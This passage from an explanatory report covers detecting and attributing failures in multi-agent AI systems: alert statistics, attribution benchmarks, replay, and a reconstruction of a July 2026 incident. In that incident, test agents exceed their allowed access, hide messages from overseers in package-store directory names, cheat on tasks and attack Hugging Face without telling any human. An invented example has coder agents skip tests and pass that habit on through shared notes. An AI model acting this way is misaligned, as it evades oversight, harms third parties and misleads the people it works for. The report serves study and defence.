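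They also acted on the warnings in ten runs, by making the orchestrator vary its searches or open more evidence. Eight runs produced usable answers. The share of tokens used after the first warning fell from 64% to 30%, but the 30% figure comes from a single failed run. The pilot therefore shows that the intervention is possible, but provides almost no evidence about how many tokens it saves.

### Ten involved runs among ten thousand

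Failures were common in both studies. Half of the runs used to test LumiMAS were faulty, and 41% of the GAIA runs failed. Harmful collective behaviour may be far rarer in ordinary use, in which case a larger share of alerts would be false alarms.

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 runs are involved in some harmful group behaviour. A detector catches 95% of involved runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

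real alerts = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

The detector flags about 109 runs, and only 9 or 10 of those alerts are correct. It classifies roughly 99% of all runs correctly, but more than nine in ten of its alerts are for harmless runs. The table repeats the calculation with the rates Solomon and colleagues measured.

| Detector | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
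|---|---|---|---|
| The example (95% caught, 1% false alarms) | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| LumiMAS on malicious web pages (94.2%, 6.0%) | 9.4 | 599 | 1.5% |
| LumiMAS on average (76.8%, 26.7%) | 7.7 | 2,667 | 0.3% |

In Solomon and colleagues' test runs, 75% of LumiMAS's alerts were correct. The warnings in the GAIA runs had similar rates of hits and false alarms, and 67% of the runs with a warning failed. The fall to 0.3% is entirely because the behaviour is rare.

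The example detector's false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.1% for half of its alerts to be real. An engineer would need about 3,000 normal runs without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%. After only 100 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Pooling alerts across agents

Collective behaviour involves several agents, so the company can look for alerts that occur together. Suppose each of the four invoicing agents has its own detector with the rates from the example, and both coders take part in each of the ten involved runs. The company could respond when any agent triggers an alert, or only when at least two do.

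| Rule for responding | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four agents | 10 | 394 | 2.5% |
| At least two agents, with independent errors | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| At least two agents, with half of each detector's false alarms shared by all four | 9 | 51 | 15% |
| At least two agents, with all false alarms shared | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Requiring two alerts works very well if the detectors' errors are independent, because two detectors will then rarely both flag the same harmless run. But the company will miss most cases in which only one agent behaves oddly. It is also likely to miss a pair in which one agent's part looks normal, as the first coder's might.

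Agents that share a model, a planner and often a detector are unlikely to trigger alerts independently. If the provider updates the model, all four agents may change their wording on the same day. An unusual customer request could make every agent take longer. In either case, the four alerts have one harmless cause and shouldn't count as four pieces of evidence.

Pooling can also reveal a change that is too small to notice in any one agent. If n agents have independent errors, averaging their scores reduces the random error by a factor of √n. When the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as informative as this number of independent agents:

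n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 agents and a modest correlation of 0.1, this comes to about nine. Adding more agents would never raise it above ten.

Detectors, like recorders, can share blind spots, so the company would do better to combine detectors that use different evidence, such as one for test times and another for unusual words agents pass to each other through the folder. Both may still react to the same unusual request, so the engineer should count how often they raise false alarms together.

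### Sampling and storage

Recording only some runs saves money but makes rare behaviour easy to miss. If the company keeps a random 1% of its 10,000 runs, it has a less than 10% chance of keeping even one of the ten involved runs. Keeping 10% raises the chance to 65%.

Sampling single events is worse for monitors that check rules. Suppose a recorder loses one event in ten at random. For 9% of the tasks that coders answered on time, the monitor will receive the task but not the answer, and will wrongly report a missed deadline. It will also miss real violations when the task is lost. The company should instead keep or drop all of a task's events together. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds further verdicts for monitors that receive only part of a record, so that a gap need not lead to a false report of a violation.

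Even whole tasks are too small a unit to sample when a habit spreads from one run to another, because a random sample may include only one of the two runs that a note connects. Recording everything the group does on one random day a week would preserve more of these connections than recording one run in seven, but it could miss a habit that starts and ends between recorded days.

A monitor doesn't have to store everything it checks. For the ten-minute rule, it only needs a list of open tasks and their deadlines, and can discard each task once a coder answers it. The company can therefore check every event but keep full records for only a few days, or longer if there is an alert. This works only if the alert comes before the company deletes the relevant records.

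### From an alert to a decision

If a person needs 15 minutes to check an alert, the 109 alerts in the example take about 27 hours. At LumiMAS's average rates, the company would need nearly 670 hours to find seven or eight real cases. With that many false alarms, staff would probably stop reading alerts carefully.

A slower second check can reduce false alarms. LumiMAS passes suspicious runs to a language model that classifies the fault or labels the run harmless, which cuts the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average. Li and colleagues also recommend using signals that need little compute throughout and a model judge only for selected runs. At 8.4 seconds a run, a judge would need more than 23 hours to process all 10,000 runs one at a time, but only about 15 minutes for the 109 that the example detector flags. However, the judge can't recover cases the first detector missed, and it may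 dismiss some real ones.

Whether to interrupt the agents depends on the costs as well as the odds. Suppose a needless pause costs C, and a pause in a real case prevents a loss of L. Pausing on every alert in the example is worthwhile if

9.5 × L > 100 × C

so L has to be at least about 10.5 times C. A bad invoice that customers have already received could easily cost that much more than a short pause, but a few wasted searches would not. Li and colleagues advise against treating warnings as automatic stop signals, because some runs recover. In one of their runs, three attempts to run a calculation failed in a row, but the group still reached a usable answer with fairly good support in its sources.

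The company can therefore match its response to the action at stake. It might record more after a weak alert, and delay a release until somebody has run the full tests. It could also check risky actions before they happen. Wang and colleagues describe a method that checks a proposed tool call against the user's request and the history so far, so the company can block that call without stopping the whole run.

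Pausing one agent may not stop a group habit. If the company pauses the second coder and starts a new one, the note will still be in the folder, and the new coder will read it when it lists the files. The company should copy the folder for the investigators, then either remove the note or give the new coder a clean folder.

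## Whether the cause of a failure can be found afterwards

After customers complain, the invoicing company's engineers have four transcripts, a log of file names and a copy of the shared folder. They want to know which agent let the rounding error through, and at which step. The first coder wrote the note, the second coder skipped the slow tests, and the reviewer accepted the code without running them. To choose among these three actions, the engineers need a rule for what counts as the cause.

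### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a rule that many later researchers have adopted. An investigator takes a mistake that an agent made at some step and replaces it with a correct action. Everything before that step stays the same, and later steps adjust to the change. Zhang and colleagues write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds, so a mistake at step t is decisive if

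Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, they choose the earliest.

In the invoicing case, all three actions could qualify. With a neutral file name in the folder, the second coder might have run the slow tests. The second coder or the reviewer would have caught the error by running them anyway. The rule therefore selects the first coder, but only because that coder acted first. The rule also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, which isn't true when coders work in parallel.

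*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. After the first coder left its note, the second coder or the reviewer could still have run the tests, so failure became inevitable only when the reviewer accepted the code. With the same evidence, engineers could blame the first coder under Zhang and colleagues' rule or the reviewer under this one. Zhang and colleagues' rule is more useful for finding where the problem began, and this one for finding the last safeguard that failed.

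### Who&When and its three judging methods

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had put together a team of agents for one question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that can browse the web and read files.

Three experts labelled each run with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason. This took about 84 hours, partly because they had to visit websites to check whether an agent had overlooked something. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They worked by reading the logs, so the labels are informed opinions about what a correction would have achieved.

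Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o find the agent and the step in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names both.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

The table shows how often each method was right when the model didn't know the correct answer to the original question.

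| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log helped the model name the agent at fault, but it was poor at naming the step. For the generated teams, all three methods named the step less accurately than random guessing. Giving the model the correct answer raised the step-by-step method's step accuracy to 25.5%. Averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the answer, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

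The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web browser as the Magentic-One agent that the experts blamed most often. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve. Because the experts blamed the browser most often, always blaming it would be a tougher baseline than a random guess.

### Where the methods of 2026 stand

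Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, tried to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on. Their tool first gives a model the task, the agents' roles and the wrong answer, and has it describe how the work should have gone. The model isn't given the agents' reasoning at this stage, so it is less likely to accept their mistaken assumptions. FALAT then marks suspicious steps and labels how each relates to later ones, which may, for example, build on an error, correct it or ignore it. Finally, a model judges whether correcting each remaining suspicious step would have prevented the failure, and compares the strongest candidate with neighbouring steps.

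FALAT identified the right step in 46.0% of the generated teams' runs and 29.1% of Magentic-One's. Zhang and colleagues used the same runs and labels, so these figures show real progress on the benchmark. Some of that progress comes from newer models, since Claude Sonnet 4 reached 38.8% and 18.9% without FALAT. The Magentic-One figure also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way because it is based on only 58 runs.

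An approximate answer may be enough if a person then reads the surrounding steps. The step FALAT picked was within five steps of the labelled one in up to 53.4% of Magentic-One runs. But that range covers up to 11 steps, and in a 33-step log a random guess would fall within it about 30% of the time.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for a different step, the first failure from which the agents never recovered. It writes checks based on the specifications of the agents' tools, any company policy and the run so far. One check might require the number of products an agent reports to match the number its tool returned. AgentRx tests every step against these checks and gives a model the list of violations, with evidence, to help it choose the critical step.

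Using GPT-5, AgentRx found the critical step in 36.4% of Magentic-One runs and 82.5% of runs by Flash, a system for handling cloud incidents. The Flash runs had a median length of three steps, and GPT-5 found 80.2% of their critical steps without the violations. The violations helped more with runs from a retail test, raising accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. They can also lead the model to the wrong step. In one run, an agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not, but AgentRx picked a much later step, where a safety filter blocked the agent.

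Barke and colleagues took their Magentic-One runs from Who&When but relabelled them. In one run, the original label marks a mistake that the group recovered from by switching to another agent, and the run became unrecoverable only after a later error. A method could therefore identify the correct step under one set of labels but not the other.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the type of error. For each of 14 types, a model decides whether the full log supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that some agent made that error. If the log supports the claim, the model then names the agent or agents responsible. This method suits errors that can be seen only by comparing several agents' actions, but it doesn't identify the step at which the error occurred.

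| Method | Runs used | What the method must name | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' methods, without the correct answer | Who&When | The earliest decisive step | 16.6% for generated teams, 8.8% for Magentic-One |
| FALAT | Who&When | The earliest decisive step | 46.0% and 29.1% |
| AgentRx | 170 runs with their own labels | The first unrecoverable failure | 36.4% to 82.5%, depending on the source of the runs |
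| VerifyMAS | Who&When and a second benchmark | The agent together with the type of error | An F1 score of 7.4 out of 100 on Who&When |

Only the results for FALAT and Zhang and colleagues' methods are directly comparable, and even those used different models. VerifyMAS has a different task, so its low score doesn't mean it is worse than FALAT. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy yet on Who&When, so the leading method may already have changed.

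Real incidents may also produce much longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) introduces a test with 1,140 failed runs averaging 156.3 steps, compared with 22.2 in Who&When. Accuracy on long logs matters because investigators already use models to read them. For example, METR used AI agents to do this after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What MAST can classify

An engineer with hundreds of failed runs may care more about which kinds of failure recur than about the exact step where each run went wrong. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 kinds. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues built it in 2025 from more than 200 records of seven agent frameworks. They used grounded theory, which means they read the records first and formed categories from what they found. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier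 version covering five frameworks and 150 tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the accompanying dataset has grown to more than 1,600 labelled records.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | Disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification |
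| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all |

These shares describe the systems that Cemri and colleagues examined. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to its own agents' runs and found that repeating steps was the most common failure, at 15.7%. A company would have to label its own runs to learn which failures are most common in its systems.

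Such counts are useful only if different people apply the labels in the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 20% by chance, κ is about 0.88. Barke and colleagues built their nine-category taxonomy in a similar way, and three people who labelled the same 30 runs reached an average κ of 0.89. This agreement is very high, but people can agree on the name of a failure and still be wrong about whether it caused the outcome.

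An engineer could file the invoicing group's skipped tests under task verification, but the notes are harder to classify. MAST's second category mostly covers agents that communicate badly, whereas the coders communicated effectively about something harmful. Counting verification failures would show the company that agents were skipping tests, but not that they had learned to do so from each other.

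MAST also fits some kinds of system better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared an orchestrator and workspace. Some of their failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own private context. Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 of the MAST records and gave 7.6% of them labels with no equivalent in MAST.

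### Reconstructed reasoning

Neither a step number nor a category explains why the second coder skipped the tests. If its model wrote down no reasoning, the engineers could try to reconstruct some with Watson, the tool mentioned earlier. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, describe its four stages:

1. A copy of the agent, with the same model and settings, receives the original prompt and the original answer and writes reasoning that could connect them. If the model can't fill a gap between two texts, it reasons from the prompt alone, and Watson discards attempts that reach a different answer.
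2. Watson hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much this changes the probabilities of the words in the answer.
3. Another model rejects any reasoning that dwells on parts of the prompt with little influence.
4. A further model summarises what the remaining versions have in common.

Since the copy already has the answer, or keeps trying until it reaches it, Watson will usually produce reasoning that leads there, whether or not the agent reasoned that way. Agreement among ten versions may only reflect how the model tends to explain things. The check on the prompt rules out some bad explanations, but two different explanations can depend on the same words. For example, the second coder might have believed the note about the reviewer, or the note might only have reminded it that the tests were slow, and both explanations depend on the file name.

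The reasoning an agent writes during a run is at least a record made at the time, but it can be misleading about why the agent acted. Rombaut and colleagues cite an experiment in which hints in a prompt changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention the hints when they explained their answers.

Rombaut and colleagues tested whether Watson's explanations help correct mistakes. A model answered 374 multiple-choice questions, a second model criticised its answers, and the first model tried again. They did this with three sets of questions and two versions of Watson. Giving the critic Watson's reasoning improved first-attempt accuracy in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

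Watson was also used on two failed attempts by a coding agent. In one, the reconstructed reasoning focused on a test file. A developer added a hint that the fix wasn't in any test file, and the agent then found the right file. That hint would have been useful even if the reconstruction was wrong, so the result is weak evidence that Watson recovered what had actually caused the agent's mistake.

Watson's second stage is probably the most useful part for the invoicing engineers. They could hide the note's name from the second coder and see whether the coder's choice changes. But if the folder contained two notes with the same advice, hiding just one might not change the choice, even though the coder was following them.

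### When no single step is decisive

The same problem can affect whole agents. Suppose three agents each check an invoice without access to one another's work, and a wrong invoice goes out if at least two skip the check. One day all three skip it.

| Agents corrected | Agents still skipping the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The wrong invoice goes out |
| Any one | 2 | The wrong invoice goes out |
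| Any two | 1 | The group catches the error |
| All three | 0 | The group catches the error |

Correcting any one of the three mistakes would not change the outcome, so none is decisive and there is no earliest decisive error to report. If only two agents had skipped the check, both mistakes would have been decisive. With the third mistake, no agent is to blame under the rule, even though the group behaved worse.

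The answer depends on how later steps adjust after a correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later steps change "to ensure correctness". If this means that later agents also do their checks properly, correcting the first agent is enough, and the rule blames that agent only because it went first. If later agents only react to what has changed, they still skip the check, because they can't see that the first agent did it.

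Rafi and colleagues offer a more general definition, the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed. In this example, any two of the three agents form such a set, so there are three equally good answers. The engineers would learn that they need to fix two agents, but not which two. Rafi and colleagues tested only the single-step case, to match the labels in Who&When, and acknowledge that their approach may not suit errors spread across several steps. VerifyMAS can attribute the same error to all three agents, though it doesn't test which corrections would have helped.

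Many researchers still look for a single cause of each failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) assumes that a single early decision introduces the error, but notes that labels for that decision are often ambiguous. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several plausible causes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure for a similar reason. Allowing several causes seems clearly better for emergent failures.

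Comparing many runs can reveal contributions to failure that can't be seen in a single run. Wang and colleagues describe FAMAS, which runs the same task repeatedly and scores agents and actions by how closely they are associated with failure. Suppose each of the three agents skips its check in half of the runs, independently of the others. The wrong invoice goes out in 75% of the runs where a given agent skips its check and 25% of the runs where it does the check. Each agent's check therefore matters, even though in a run where all three skip, no single agent could have prevented the error by doing its check.

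This comparison fails if a note in the shared folder makes all three skip the check every time, because their choices never differ. The engineers would have to remove the note instead. Writing the note could then count as the decisive error, but an agent may have written it during an earlier run, in which case that step wouldn't be in the failed run's log.

An established habit is even harder to trace. After a week, the coders' folder might contain a dozen notes with similar advice. Removing any one would leave eleven, so no single note would be decisive. The engineers could reasonably say that the collection of notes caused the failure, but methods that must identify one agent and one step can't return that answer.

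### Running the episode again

Methods that read logs rely on a judgement about what would have happened after a correction. Replay tests that judgement directly. Wang and colleagues describe DoVer, which changes a suspect message or plan and reruns the rest of the work. SymTrace saves snapshots of how events depend on each other, so that everything before the change stays fixed. Replay differs from fault injection because it starts with a failure that has already happened.

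The invoicing engineers could restore the folder to its state on the day of the failure and restart the second coder just before it listed the files. They would keep the note's original name in some reruns and use a neutral name in others. Everything else should be the same, including the model, its settings and the coder's earlier conversation.

One rerun of each kind would prove very little, because a language model's choices are partly random. Suppose the coder skips the slow tests 80% of the time with the note and 50% of the time without it. With one rerun of each kind, there is a 40% chance that it skips them only with the note, a 10% chance that it skips them only without the note, and a 50% chance that it does the same thing both times.

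The number of reruns needed per condition is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.8 and 0.5, n is about 38.5, so the engineers need 39 reruns with the note and 39 without it.

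| Rates to tell apart | Reruns per condition |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 10 |
| 80% and 50% | 39 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |

The invented request in the span tree took 88 seconds and 19,300 tokens. Even rerunning the whole request 78 times would take only about 1.5 million tokens and two hours. Testing ten suspect steps against one shared set of unchanged runs would take 429 reruns, with up to a 40% chance of at least one false finding if the tests were independent. A stricter threshold of 0.5% per test fixes this but raises the total to 726 reruns. It therefore makes sense to shorten the list of suspects first with a method such as FALAT, though it may leave out the step that caused the failure.

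Collective habits can take far more work to test. To find out whether the coders would have developed their convention without the first note, the engineers would have to run all four agents for a week in each rerun. Seventy-eight reruns add up to a year and a half of the group's work, though the company could run many copies at once. The engineers couldn't count each coder's daily tasks as separate reruns, because tasks within the same group influence each other.

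Reusing the original random draws, as Mahale recommends, would make comparisons less noisy, but only if someone had saved them. Otherwise, even a large experiment leaves some doubt about the particular failure. Suppose the engineers establish that the coder skips the tests in 80 out of 100 cases with the note and 50 out of 100 without it. If the note never discourages skipping, it made the difference in 30 of the 80 cases where the coder had the note and skipped the tests, or 37.5%. If it sometimes does, the share could be as high as 62.5%. The engineers would have good evidence that such notes are harmful, but they couldn't be confident that this note caused this failure.

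### Changed models and environments

Replay also depends on having the same model. If the provider has updated or withdrawn it, the engineers can only study how a newer version responds to the note. Suppose the newer version skips the tests in just 5% of reruns with the note in place. The original failure may have been unusual, or the old model may have been much easier to influence, and the engineers can't tell which from these reruns. They can make a fair comparison by running the new model with and without the note, but the result applies only to the new model.

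The agents' environment may also have changed. A web page that an agent read may be gone, the planner may have a new prompt, and other agents may have added files to the folder. Restoring a saved copy of the folder reverses changes to the files, but not to outside services. The engineers also have to disconnect anything with real effects, or each rerun might send customers another set of invoices.

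One solution is to give the agent the tool results saved from the original run. This works until the agent does something new, which is likely after a correction. If the second coder runs the slow tests this time, the old log has no result for them. The engineers can run the tests on a copy of the code if they saved the right version. But if the coder asks a supplier for a missing exchange rate, nobody can know what the supplier would have replied that day. The engineers could have a person or a model invent a reply, but the outcome of the replay would then partly depend on it.

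## How much could be reconstructed of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Investigators couldn't replay the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the model that ran about 95% of the agents. They had to work from existing records. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, so it had no plan for recording communication between them. But the agents communicated through a store of software packages, and the store kept most of their messages.

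Most of what is publicly known about the attack is in two reports from 26 August 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack and how it responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and discusses how reliable the records are. It is by two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

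### Messages in directory names

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, where an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to everything outside it. The agents all installed software from one shared copy of Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

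Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could create directories in the store. It put a request for help in a directory's name, and other agents listed the directories and replied in the same way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

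The invented coders' notes in file names worked similarly, and here too the shared medium carried no trace identifier from writer to reader. The agents partly made up for this by signing messages with names they chose for themselves.

### The warnings between May and July

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong four times before they connected their agents with Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
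|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders linked to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | An outage of the store, and an administrator account that nobody had authorised | Responders took the store offline, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the store; testing resumed on 7 July |
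| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests connected with the store | Responders began stopping ExploitGym that day and found the link to Hugging Face on the next |

In May, the data existed and a team had noticed the problem. OpenAI doesn't say whom that team told, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July, so communication between teams probably failed.

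On 27 June, the responders had both the data and the link, since they had identified the message board and the evaluation behind it, but they did not stop the run. Letting it continue may have seemed reasonable at the time, because network scanning is less surprising in a hacking test than elsewhere. The agents had gained administrator access to the store a day earlier, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders knew this.

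The response to the outage on 5 July was much more thorough, but it treated the problem mainly as a security flaw in the store. The leaders of the response didn't recognise the significance of the agents' communication, which other responders had identified eight days earlier. The rebuilt store blocked the old route to administrator access but still let agents create directories. The agents had a new message board within two days of the restart.

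OpenAI reports no alert during the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role.

By then, the evidence still had to be connected across two companies. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and was told that they already had been. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside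 storage account. Because a credential is a long random string, the credential match was far stronger evidence than an unusual phrase in a file name would have been.

In the first three cases, OpenAI already had enough data to investigate further. This account comes from OpenAI alone, since Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its failures, and it acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

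None of the agents told a human about the cheating or the attack either. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so.

### What Hugging Face could see from outside

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Hugging Face said it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

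Hugging Face published a much more detailed timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage describing about 17,600 recovered actions, in about 6,280 groups, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used for the attack, and matched them with its own server logs. Much of the material was encrypted, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it with the help of GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run.

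According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions, about 44% of the total, took place on 11 July. The agents' message board was also busiest that day. The two records come from different companies' systems, so their agreement is good evidence that both reconstructions correctly identify the main phase of the attack.

Hugging Face could establish a great deal about what happened to its servers, but its server logs contained neither the agents' private reasoning nor the message board inside OpenAI. From a list of 17,600 actions alone, it couldn't tell whether it had been attacked by one persistent agent or several hundred, why they chose Hugging Face, or how they had got out of OpenAI's systems. Willison (2026) was still waiting for OpenAI to explain the escape when, on 28 July, he wrote about the timeline in *Anatomy of a Frontier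 Lab Agent Intrusion*.

The reconstruction also relied on some luck. The agents' logs had survived on a sandbox that belonged to neither company, rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. If the agents had deleted them, Hugging Face would have had only the records from its own servers.

### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the part of the store's cache that had served as the main message board. The copy contained about 20 million files and directories, most of them not messages.

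The agents had made the messages fairly easy to find. They began directory names with "zz" so that the messages would appear at the top of their usual tool's listings, which were in reverse alphabetical order.

| Stage of the reduction | Number |
|---|---|
| Files and directories in the copy | About 20 million |
| Names beginning with "zz" | About 1.2 million |
| Of these, fragments of 5,855 identified files | About 1.05 million |
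| Of these, identified messages that were not files | About 63,000 |

The identified files and messages number nearly 69,000. The total of more than 70,000 also includes an estimate of how many more are among about 82,000 entries that simple text rules couldn't classify. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the files but ran or read far fewer.

This filter would have missed an agent that didn't follow the "zz" convention, so Wijk and colleagues examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher. They found nothing that looked like deliberate communication, but over 90% of a sample of these entries appeared to come from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

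The messages alone were hard to interpret. At first, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a large joint project. On their third visit, when they could trace the messages to transcripts, they learned that it was part of an agent's name. Until then, they also hadn't been sure that each name belonged to a single agent.

The agents had the same difficulty with names. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which prove that a message comes from the holder of a particular secret key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published public keys and 429 messages carried signatures. Anyone relying on the names in unsigned messages has to check them against the transcripts.

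### The first sample missed most of the attack

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the flaws the agents had used. Selecting transcripts this way mainly finds what the investigators already know to look for.

Wijk and colleagues tested the sample of transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript in the sample. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. So most of the attack's communication came from agents whose transcripts the investigators didn't have.

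For the third visit, OpenAI broadened its search to any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, giving the investigators about 1,300 including the first set. They repeated the test with another 100 random messages.

| Result of tracing a message | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote it | 93 |
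| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity. With a sample of 100, the first figure could be anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%, and the second from about 86% to 97%. Even so, this set is much better than the first.

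An agent that joined the attack without using the main board would have been missing from both the test sample and the selected transcripts, because the test sampled messages from that board and the search selected transcripts that mentioned it. The test therefore shows that the investigators had nearly all of the board's users, but it is weaker evidence that they had nearly all of the attackers.

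The count of 700 attackers also depends on how "attacker" is defined. An AI classifier counted agents that did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials. Wijk and colleagues add that some agents may have taken part only briefly. A narrower definition would probably give a lower number.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators couldn't tell which of two agents had acted first.

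They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example from a clock command or a web server's reply. They estimated the times in between by assuming that every transcript entry took equally long. If an agent checked the time at 10:00 and again ten entries later at 10:20, they would date the entry halfway between to 10:10. These estimates are rough, because one tool call may take a second and the next several minutes.

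The researchers tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. However, most of these tests were easy because known times tend to occur close together.

OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The investigators had read ten of these times directly from the transcripts, and those were correct to within a few seconds. They had estimated the other ten, which were correct to within a few minutes. Ten checks are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If a quarter of the estimates had been badly wrong, there would still have been about a 6% chance that all ten looked fine. Wijk and colleagues warn that some of the times may be hours off.

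The two August reports agree closely on the main events. They date the discovery of working credentials to 09:40 and 09:41 on 10 July, and the first leak from a Hugging Face server to about 04:40 and 04:38 the next day. The reports aren't entirely independent, because Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details.

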